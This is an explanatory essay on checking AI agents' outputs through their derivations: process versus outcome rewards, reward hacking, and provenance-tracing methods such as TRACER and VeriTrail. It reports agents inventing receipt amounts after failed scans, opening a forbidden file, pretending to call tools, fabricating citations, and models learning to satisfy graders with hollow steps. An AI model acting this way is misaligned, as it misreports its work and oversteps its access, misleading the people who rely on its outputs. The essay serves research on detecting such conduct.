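Lean's check is powerful partly because a formal proof contains its own derivation. Lean examines every step from accepted starting points to the theorem, but ignores how the agents found those steps. A cell that contains $63.10 includes no derivation, and the employee cannot tell from the cell whether the amount is right. The case for ignoring how an output was derived is therefore convincing for outputs that have a complete check, one that only a correct output can pass. Such outputs don't have to contain a derivation. The factors of 8,633, for example, can be checked by multiplying them.

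Even a complete check establishes only the statement it was given. Quanta Magazine notes that people must still confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians meant to prove. A commenter on Computational Complexity's post explains that a mistake in Python may cause a tolerable bug, but a contradictory or incorrect definition makes everything built on it wrong. The checker could also have a bug. Another commenter reports that such bugs seem to appear only in examples designed to exploit them. That is reassuring about human proofs but somewhat less so about agents that try huge numbers of approaches, although a different checker can test the same proof independently.

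A correct statement can also answer a different question from the one people cared about. The Clay Institute's rules allow an outside force to act on the fluid, but most experts were more interested in whether a fluid could reach infinite speed without one, which was still unknown that month. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method could never work without a highly contrived force. OpenAI's proof solves the official problem, but a person who knew the field, rather than Lean, had to judge which problem mattered.

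Lean could not settle the dispute over credit either. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced related results, for which they had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to that work and benefited from it. Buckmaster also said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that it started after hearing a rumour about their progress, but that its researchers and agents did not see their work before it was released. OpenAI cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

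All of this concerns how the theorem was derived, not whether it is true. The agents' logs could show whether an agent had opened one of Buckmaster's drafts, but not whether training data had shaped the model's ideas, because training takes place before the run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider question as whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. That question matters a great deal to a mathematician deciding where to type a half-finished proof, and the correctness of OpenAI's theorem doesn't help answer it.

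Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa uncontroversially deserve some credit, since Quanta Magazine reports that both groups relied heavily on a strategy they developed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes results as attributable to specific authors, who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. It also describes proofs as a way to understand why a conclusion is true, and a proof can pass a computer check without providing that understanding. Buckmaster apologised for one of his machine-verified papers, which he called "AI slop", because he had not had time to make it readable.

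Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends machine-found proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have long accepted arguments too large for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Interpreting an AI system's output may take many people, as it does with some human proofs. He seems right about acceptance, because a correct but unreadable proof needs more work, which mathematicians can do only if they keep the proof.

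### Rejecting the output or distrusting the agent

The employee has to decide whether to use this spreadsheet and how far to trust the agent with the next one. The five arguments affect these two decisions differently.

| Argument | When it applies | What it is a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nobody has checked the value independently | Leave the value unused until someone checks it |
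| Reliability | The agent will do similar work, and no complete check is available | Trust its later outputs less |
| Accountability | Others must trace entries that they cannot easily check afresh | Reject the record, or supply the missing sources |
| Incentives | Acceptance affects training, ratings or purchases | Withhold the reward |
| Authorisation | The person in control of the source has not consented | Stop using what came from it, unless a permitted source supplies it too |

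With the smudged receipt, she should reject the $21.50 but has little reason to distrust the agent, which entered what the file reader returned. A better scanner would help more than a better agent. If the Mythos model had reported the leak, its result would still have been unusable, but reporting it would have been a reason to trust the model more.

Distrust can also be limited to particular conditions. The agent in run C read three scans correctly and invented amounts only after the file reader failed, so the record is strong evidence about what it does when a tool fails and much weaker evidence about what it does when everything works. For the next trip, the employee might reasonably accept entries that follow successful reads and check by hand any that follow an error. Run B calls for a different precaution, moving the forbidden file to a folder the agent cannot open.

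In run B's spreadsheet, she can delete the last two amounts and retype them from her paper receipts. The new file will contain the same numbers as the old one, and she can submit it without reservation. She still has the same reason to be careful with the agent.

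## Rewarding the steps or the result in training

Outcome supervision trains or grades a model by its final result alone, while process supervision uses the steps that lead to that result. If the reward in training depends only on whether a spreadsheet's total matches, an agent gets the same reward for an invented amount as for one it read from a receipt. The researchers who compared human and agent workers suspected that such rewards teach agents to invent entries, and others have run relevant experiments.

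### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same task. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes experiments with GRPO that subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score and reinforce the attempts whose results are positive.

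Suppose a developer trains an agent on the receipts and gives a reward of 1 if the total equals $160.75 and 0 otherwise. One group of attempts contains runs A, B and C, plus an honest run in which the agent leaves two cells empty and reports the failed scans. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. Subtracting the average gives +0.25 for each of runs A, B and C and −0.75 for the honest run. Training on this group makes the agent more likely to invent two amounts and less likely to report failure. A grader that examined the steps could reverse this, but only if it recognised that two amounts in run C had no source.

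A program can often grade arithmetic or code. For other work, developers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the score a solution deserves. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of reward model that both score a solution after every step but learn from different labels. An outcome reward model is trained with every step labeled by whether the final answer matched the reference answer. A process reward model is trained with each step labeled by whether the steps so far are correct. Human annotators provide the information for these labels by marking the first major mistake.

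In one of their problems, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. The table shows a model's answer and the labels it would get if an annotator marked the second step as the first mistake.

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 face masks every day | correct | correct |
| Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
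| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

Developers can use either kind of reward model to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of many finished solutions.

Scoring every step does not by itself make supervision process-based. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for step *k* of a solution to question *q* as

*r*<sub>k</sub> = P(correct final answer | *q*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>k</sub>).

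This still values a step by its likely result. If "correct" means the total matches the card statement, a plug figure that guarantees a match earns the highest possible reward.

### The founding experiments

The early case for supervising process was partly about safety. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) points out that astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, wanted AI systems that people could trust for the same reason. Such systems could help with decisions whose results take decades to appear. They would also avoid the risk that a capable enough system finds it easier to corrupt an outcome measure than to do the work.

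Ought was unsure whether such systems could compete. It conceded that training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, and that this approach had already won out in computer vision and language processing. A reply to Ought on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss such proposals, suggests that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome. That seems right where the outcome can be checked completely, as with a computer-checked proof, but few everyday tasks allow such a check.

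Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison later that year, using grade-school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. Their most outcome-based method started from five worked examples and reinforced solutions that reached the correct answer. They counted reasoning errors only in solutions with correct final answers, because checking the answer already catches solutions with wrong ones.

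| Training | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
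| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model that learned only from correct answers made far more reasoning errors. The headline fall in reasoning error, from 14.0% to 3.4%, exaggerates the effect of supervision because the 14.0% comes from an earlier and larger model that had only seen worked examples in its prompt.

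Surprisingly, the lowest reasoning error came from an outcome reward model. Its predictions matched the process labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They conclude that low reasoning error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

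The error rates are too rough for the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% to be meaningful. The 3.4% becomes 0.0% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong, and 6.8% if one is enough. Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics is a favourable case for outcome supervision, because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

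In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder mathematics problems and much more feedback. They trained their largest models from GPT-4 and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. A ten-step solution with an estimate of 0.98 for every step scores 0.82. If one estimate drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

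The process reward model chose one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice had the correct final answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. The process-based method, which is supposed to be safer, also performed better here, although Ought had worried that process-based systems would be less capable.

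But these figures count correct final answers, so they do not show how many of the chosen solutions were sound. The grading used to train the outcome reward model had the same weakness, since it marked a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. In a smaller and better-controlled experiment, Lightman and colleagues replaced that grading with verdicts from their large process reward model. This noticeably improved the outcome reward model, though process supervision still did better. They trained only reward models, so their results do not show how a problem-solving model would change if it were trained against one.

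### The turn to checkable answers

Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a prominent reasoning model without process reward models, which score individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero, the model's forerunner, with rules that checked the final answer and the format of the response. For reasoning tasks, the company avoided learned reward models of either outcomes or steps because of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's development, lists further reasons for dropping process reward models: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one is correct, and the reward model needs retraining.

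By November 2025 DeepSeek had returned to judging the reasoning, at least for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain that correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning and that many proofs have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the model that scored them had also supplied the rewards.

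They reward the model that writes proofs for being honest about failure. Up to 0.76 of the reward depends on the proof and up to 0.24 on the model's assessment of it. If a proof is worthless, a model that accurately describes its flaws can earn 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A similar rule for the receipts would give the agent some credit for reporting two failed scans and more for reading all five.

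### Step rewards for agents that use tools

An agent's run may contain dozens of steps, and one reward at the end gives little information about which of them helped. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were wrong, depending on the set of tasks. In failed runs, between 25.5% and 64.3% were correct. Rewarding only the result would reinforce the wrong steps in successful runs and discourage the correct steps in failed ones.

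*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that the creators of ToolRL, a training method, found rewards for the final outcome too weak a signal to improve an agent's choice of tools. Several methods therefore reward individual steps. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes its own versions of two of them. Its version of StepTool rewards a tool choice that matches a reference run or makes progress towards one, and its version of AgentPRM trains a reward model to estimate how promising a decision is and how much progress it makes. An agent could score well on either measure while using a source it had no permission to open.

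Rewards and penalties for tool use can also backfire. *VTool-R1* (2025) trained models to reason about charts and tables with image tools. When it penalised incorrect tool use, the models stopped using tools altogether. Rewarding successful calls instead led to calls that looked right but added nothing to the reasoning. The paper went back to rewarding only the final answer.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a more successful attempt with a customer-support agent. Under an earlier reward, the agent had nearly stopped consulting its knowledge base. The developers added a bonus of 0.2*pq*, where *p* measures how well the evidence supports the answer's claims and *q* depends on whether the agent consulted the required sections. The bonus countered this neglect of the knowledge base, but doubling its weight to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%.

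The cap on the total reward may be part of the reason. Suppose the answer itself scores 0.7, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 1. With the smaller bonus the total is 0.86, so a better answer would still earn more. With the larger bonus the total would be 1.02, which the cap reduces to 1, so the agent gains nothing by improving the answer.

### Whether outcome rewards increase fabrication

The most direct evidence comes from a medical agent that searches guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts before it answers. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) first trained the agent on well-supported examples and then rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without adequate support from a cited source rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen, Zhang and Cai call this share the fabrication rate, although it also includes claims with no citation.

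Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that correctly recommends a heart drug but claims, with a citation, that it reduces events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction. A clinician who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely.

They then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if every claim had support. A separate model estimated the probability that the cited material supported each claim, and every claim had to score above 0.7. Leaving aside smaller terms for the relevance and number of searches, the reward works out as follows:

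| Answer | Claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | All supported, average score 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 |
| Wrong | All supported, average score 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Correct | At least one unsupported | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 |

A correct answer with one unsupported claim therefore ranks below a wrong answer with good support. With this stricter reward, the fabrication rate fell to 4.7%, compared with 12.8% when Chen and colleagues kept the bonus for supported claims but gave credit for every correct answer. Accuracy was 75.1%, so the stricter reward did not make the agent less accurate. These results come from a model with 7 billion parameters. A replication with a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but much larger models remain untested.

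In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues tested models with requests that required a tool the models did not have, such as one for the current time in a particular village. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised the rate at which the model pretended to use a tool from 34.8% to 90.2%. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised the rate.

When Yin and colleagues trained the model to call tools without writing out its reasoning first, the rate reached only 41.4%. They conclude that the written reasoning matters more than reinforcement learning itself. But this model also improved less on the training task, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the model that reasoned. Part of the difference in rates may therefore reflect how much each model changed.

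Fake citations give weaker evidence about rewards. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models that had only learned to predict text and 56.7% after later training to become assistants. That later training includes supervised examples as well as rewards, and no experiment varied the reward alone, so reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation. Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not.

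Naboulsi did show how a grader that doesn't check whether cited works exist could encourage the behaviour. A preference model given only surface features of the citations preferred the assistants' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

Training can also make a model worse at recognising fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), versions of a persuasion-trained model from later in training were worse than earlier ones at identifying the same fabricated claims.

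Outcome rewards do not always have this effect, however, and Bottman and Oblomkov derived a rough condition for when they do. Suppose an unchecked claim always pays *b*, while an attempt to support an answer pays *r* if a checker accepts it, which happens with probability *p*. To a first approximation, training favours the honest attempt when

*pr* / *b* > 1.

In one of their tasks, a model examines a buggy program. It can bluff by calling the program correct, which the reward does not check, or it can report a bug and supply an input that makes the program fail. Across seven conditions with small models, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model's attempts became more reliable during training. In another task, a reward that gave no credit for unproved claims kept models between 90% and 99.5%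 honest throughout.

For the receipts, an invented pair of amounts that fits the total always passes the check, so *b* = 1. If another way of reading the failed scans works 70% of the time and also earns a reward of 1, the ratio is 0.7 and training favours inventing amounts. The developer could raise the reward for amounts with a source above 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, or give no reward for amounts without one. The second option is probably safer, because very large rewards for honesty caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

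### Sound steps from an invented amount

Process supervision usually checks whether each step is sound given the steps before it. A derivation check also covers whether the chain starts from legitimate inputs. Most of the steps in Run C are sound given the earlier ones, but the chain does not start from legitimate inputs.

| Step in run C | Sound given the earlier steps? | Does it rest on the receipts? |
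|---|---|---|
| Enter $18.40, $42.00 and $9.75 | yes | yes |
| Enter $61.00 and $29.60 | no visible error | no |
| Add the five amounts to get $160.75 | yes | only $70.15 of it |
| Find that the total matches the card statement | yes | only $70.15 of it |

If the agent then converted the total to euros or worked out a daily average, each of those steps could also be sound.

This issue hardly arises in the original experiments because a word problem contains its own inputs. If a solution wrongly said that Tyrion had four outings a day, the annotator could see the mistake by rereading the question. But an agent gets its inputs through its tools, so a grader needs the tool results as well as the agent's account of them.

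Process supervision can include a derivation check if its labelling rules require one. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, an unavoidable external failure, such as a web page that doesn't load, counts as neutral, and fabricating evidence counts as wrong. Later steps that depend on a wrong step also count as wrong until the agent corrects it. By these rules, run C's failed reads would be neutral, while its two invented entries and the total would be wrong. Opening the forbidden file in run B would probably count as a policy violation.

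A solution can have correct steps throughout and still not use the skill that a test is meant to measure. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model estimated their size, tried nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until one set matched. This would be good enough for someone who only needed the primes, but Ren and colleagues classify it as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. They found such shortcuts behind 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers from various leading models, and they note that a check for wrong steps may miss them.

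### Costs, familiar methods and written reasoning

Step labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens (pieces of text) per problem to supply a final answer, but hundreds to supply a full solution. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions for people to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Outside mathematics, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes accurate labels for errors in long arguments as costly and slow to produce. It also describes whether process supervision in mathematics carries over to fields such as medicine or law as an open question.

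Automation has weakened this objection. Automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. Chen and colleagues also used a model to test every citation during training.

Graders may also prefer steps they recognise. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can improve a computer chip's layout by measuring its power use and area, whereas judging each design decision requires detailed expertise. An expert could easily mark down an unfamiliar decision that works. Rewarding an agent for matching a reference run creates the same bias. Fan and colleagues found a different bias in model graders, which label too many steps as correct and have trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. Checking sources depends less on familiarity, because an agent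 that reads a crumpled receipt by an unfamiliar method has still taken the amount from the receipt.

The hardest objection to answer is that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short at successive points and making it answer immediately. If the final answer was already just as likely near the start, the rest of the reasoning had little influence. Rewarding correct answers in training reduced the reasoning's influence in 19 of 40 tasks. In 18 tasks that influence ended close to zero, which suggests that the answer was determined before the model wrote anything. The models were small, and a little supervised training beforehand helped, as did an extra reward for reasoning that affected the answer.

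Rewarding the written steps directly does not remove the problem, because training on any check can teach a model to only appear to satisfy it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which process-supervised models learned to write steps that looked logical but had no connection to the final answer.

Even a logged tool call doesn't show that the agent used what it found. Chen and colleagues replaced the material their agents had retrieved with irrelevant text. The agent trained with the stricter reward lost 17 points of accuracy, while the agent rewarded only for correct answers lost 5. This second agent had searched the medical literature but then answered largely from memory.

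## How a derivation check is built

The medical agent that searched the literature and then answered largely from memory would have left a run record full of relevant sources. Comparing an output with its sources can answer three questions, and the answers can differ:

- *Support*: does the source's content justify the value or claim?
- *Availability*: did the agent receive the source before it wrote the value?
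- *Use*: did the value depend on the source, so that a different source would have led to a different value?

Suppose an agent reads a receipt for $42.00 but enters that amount because it appears in a note in its memory from an old expense claim. The receipt supports the entry, but the agent did not use it. Conversely, Wang and colleagues point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

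### The record and who writes it

Every method below needs a run record, or at least the part that contains the sources. For the receipts, the record should include the list of permitted sources, the order of events and the full result of every tool call. Full results matter because a search through a shortened one can miss an amount that the agent saw. A checksum for each file would let a later reader tell whether someone has changed it.

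The tools, or the software that runs them, have to write this record. If the agent in run C kept its own log, it could write that receipt 4 came to $61.00. The log would then match the spreadsheet, and a check that compared them would pass the invented amount.

The agent should not be able to edit the record either. Software can make edits detectable by storing in each entry a checksum of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the checksum stored after it. Without such protection, anyone relying on the record has to trust whoever holds it not to have changed it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of this kind of protection, or of signed records, in the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they reviewed.

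More detailed logging doesn't solve the harder problems. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that agent logs record searches, retrieved papers and executed code, but not which evidence supports which claim. Wang and colleagues add that no log, however detailed, records whether the output would have been different without a particular input. They advise developers to log individual steps rather than every token. The money saved should go towards people who use fixed rules to judge whether evidence supports a claim, and towards software that can replay a run with one thing changed.

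### Matching values and quotations

The simplest method is a grounding check. A program extracts the values and quotations from the output, standardizes their format (so that "$42.00" matches "42.00"), searches for them in the results of permitted tool calls, and reports any it can't find. The check needs no second model and takes a fraction of a second.

*Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which describes a system for writing literature surveys, used such a check on the system's stored descriptions of its source papers. The check found 195 of 200 titles and 503 of 506 authors' surnames in the source documents. The paper calls this a test of traceability, not of whether the descriptions are correct. For instance, a surname could match because it appears in a paper's reference list, even if that person did not write the paper. When two models separately compared 20 descriptions with their sources,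 one found unsupported content in three places.

Short numbers are the main weakness of exact matching because a value like "5" appears in almost any document, whereas an amount such as $63.10 is distinctive. A check can reduce chance matches by requiring the agent to state where it found the value and searching only there.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known collection of datasets for testing time-series classifiers, used this approach for quotations. One agent read the publication behind each dataset and filled in a form. It had to quote the decisive sentence with its location and was told not to use prior knowledge. A second agent read every listed reference before it saw the form, then marked each decisive claim as confirmed with a quotation, misquoted, not found, contradicted or omitted. The human auditors decided cases where the agents disagreed or had little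 confidence. Reading the references first is a sensible precaution, because a reviewer who starts with the form may look only for passages that agree with it.

### Recomputing derived values

A total or an average may not appear in any source, so exact matching would reject it even if it is right. A program can instead repeat the calculation on the rows that the tools returned and compare the results, allowing for rounding. The second agent in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* similarly worked out each entry on the form again from the evidence it had verified.

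Recomputing a figure requires knowing which calculation the agent meant. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analysed visits to an online shop. It reported that 31.30% of users abandoned their sessions between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out. Among South African visitors on mobile devices, 67.3% had added an item and 36% had reached the checkout, and the chatbot subtracted the second figure from the first. The result is a share of all these visitors. As a share of those who had added an item, it would be 31.3/67.3, or about 46.5%. Both calculations are correct, and a program can't tell from the number alone which one a reader will assume.

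### Pointers that code fills in

In the methods so far, the agent writes a value and a program then looks for its source. A developer can instead have the agent write only a pointer, such as "the total on receipt 4", and have code copy the value from that place into the output. For a calculation, the agent writes an expression made of pointers and code evaluates it. The code can then record the value's where-provenance exactly, as a database does when a query copies a cell.

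Law and colleagues built most of such a system. Their chatbot's tools save each result and the steps that produced it in a table, where each entry has an identifier. The chatbot must attach identifiers to every claim and can combine them with arithmetic. The 31.30% has the identifiers of the two percentages attached, with a minus sign between them. A user who hovers over the number sees the filters, the two percentages and the subtraction.

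The chatbot still types the 31.30% itself, so it could attach the right identifiers to the wrong number. Having code insert the result would prevent this. VeriTrail, a system described later in this section, handles quotations this way. Its model picks sentences by number, and code discards any number that doesn't match a sentence and looks up the rest, so the model cannot invent a quotation.

This method gives the most direct evidence of use of any described here, because the value in the output is copied from the source. In run C, the agent would have had nothing to point to for the last two receipts, so the code would have left those cells empty. But the method guarantees only that the value was copied. The agent may point to the wrong receipt, or choose a cell because it contains a number the agent already had in mind. It could also save an invented amount to a file and point to that,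 so the code should accept pointers only to results that tools obtained from permitted sources. The method also doesn't work for much of what agents write, such as a judgment that a contract is risky, because there is no cell to copy it from.

Law and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from seeing the steps, in two experiments with 90 participants each. Compared with no explanation, the citations made participants rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. Participants also rated incorrect claims lower with citations than with program code. This is encouraging because an explanation that raised trust in every claim would be harmful.

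### Provenance that the model writes

Sentences often paraphrase a source or draw a conclusion from it, and neither matching nor pointers can handle that well. In *TRACER* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues trained a model to write a provenance record with every sentence of its answer. The model answers questions about images with the help of tools that describe pictures, read text in them, search the web and calculate. Each record names a tool call, the relevant piece of its result and one of three relations:

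- *Quotation*: the sentence reuses the result directly.
- *Compression*: the sentence condenses it.
- *Inference*: the sentence follows from it.

With the receipts, copying $63.10 would be a quotation, and reporting that the meals were the largest expense would be an inference.

A verifier then checks whether the record has the right format, whether the named tool call took place, whether the cited evidence is in the result, and whether the evidence supports the sentence in the way the record states. The first two checks are simple look-ups. The last requires judgment, so TRACER uses a language model for it.

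The results of these checks enter the reward during training, which is

*R* = *A* · *T* · (*w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> · cited calls / all calls).

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct, and *T* is 1 if every provenance record passes every check. Each is 0 otherwise, so one false record cancels the reward for a correct answer. The fraction is the share of the model's tool calls that a valid record cites, and it discourages pointless tool use. If the model makes four calls and validly cites three, the fraction is 0.75.

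| Training | Correct answers | Traceability accuracy | Tool calls on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of tool use | 70.9% | not applicable | 4,949 |
| Imitation of tool use with provenance records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| The same, followed by the reward above | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |

The gain over the first row is 7.3 percentage points. This is a fairer comparison than the 23.8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro that Yu and colleagues emphasise, because Gemini had no training on these tasks. A 7.3-point gain is still a good result, since the extra records might have distracted the model from the question.

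Removing *T* from the reward lowered traceability accuracy by only about two points, to 91.7%, while removing the fraction lowered it to 87.3%. The strict condition probably adds less than the formula suggests because the fraction already rewards valid citations. A language model also assigns the traceability scores by judging records, much as in training, and a model trained against such checks may learn to satisfy the judge.

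One of the paper's examples shows how far these records can be trusted. Asked when a manufacturer in a picture had first entered motorcycle racing, the model called an image describer, a text reader and a web search, and its answer cited only the describer and the search. The paper concludes that the text reader was redundant. But leaving out a citation is also just the model's own report of what it used, and the model may well have confirmed the manufacturer's name from the text it read. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that verifying provenance does not prove that the model used the evidence internally.

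### Tracing a claim back through intermediate steps

An agent that summarises a long book may summarise chapters first, then groups of chapters, then the whole. An error can enter at any stage. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, represent such a process as a graph in which every piece of text is a node, with an arrow from each input to the text that a step produced from it. The check works backwards:

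1. Split the final text into separate claims.
2. For one claim, take the texts that went into the final step and number their sentences. Ask a language model which sentences bear on the claim.
3. Ask the model whether this evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it, or is inconclusive.
4. Go back one step. After a favourable or inconclusive verdict, look only at the inputs of texts that supplied evidence. After an unfavourable one, look at the inputs of every text just examined, in case the model overlooked something.
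5. Stop at the original sources, or after a chosen number of unfavourable verdicts in a row.

Microsoft's article *VeriTrail* traces a claim about legislative efforts to reduce the cost of diabetes supplies in the United States. After four rounds, the check ends at a quotation in a news article about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices. Another claim, that trouble repairing electric-car batteries contributes to slow car sales in China, fails two rounds in a row. None of the texts examined supported it, so the check places the error in the final answer, and so a developer knows which step to repair.

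Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles. The table compares it with a common alternative that retrieves the source passages most similar to a claim and asks a model for a verdict.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught (books / news) | Flagged claims that were really unsupported (books / news) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after 1 unfavourable verdict | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
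| VeriTrail, stopping after 3 | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Retrieving similar passages | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |

A user who stops after one verdict catches most unsupported claims, but more than half of the warnings for the books are false. Stopping after three makes the warnings much more reliable but misses nearly half of the unsupported claims about the news. Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. The five human annotators had an agreement score of only 0.49 on the news claims, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

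The cost was $0.06 to $2.12 per claim, depending on the model and stopping rule, compared with $1.65 to $2.41 for human annotation. Each news graph had more than 114,000 nodes, of which the check examined about 1% or fewer.

An arrow in the graph records only that a step received a text, while the verdicts concern whether the text supports the output. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore write that the trail documents how the output "may have been derived" from the source. The trail would look the same if the model had gotten its information about the North Carolina bill from its training data rather than from the article.

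### Inferring sources from similar text

Sometimes nobody has planned for a check, and the agent has written no citations. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, describe a program that runs beside an agent and guesses the source of each sentence from its wording. For one sentence of output, it proceeds as follows:

1. Represent every word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings.
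2. In each input document, search for the stretch of text whose words best match those of the sentence.
3. Compare the sentence as a whole with the best stretch from each document, and choose the document with the highest similarity.
4. Use the similarity as the source's share of the sentence, and assign the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

In one recorded session, this calculation attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. The 28% is the remainder after subtracting the prompt's share and does not measure what the model knew. A loose paraphrase is less similar to its source than a close one, so it raises the model's apparent share even if every fact came from the document.

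Comparing stretches of text works better than comparing the output with every input sentence. A web page may have thousands of sentences and a user's prompt only two or three, so the page is likely to contain a close match by chance. Comparing stretches was about 17 times as fast and identified the right type of source (web page, prompt or model) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model had written them, versus 41% to 57% for comparing every sentence.

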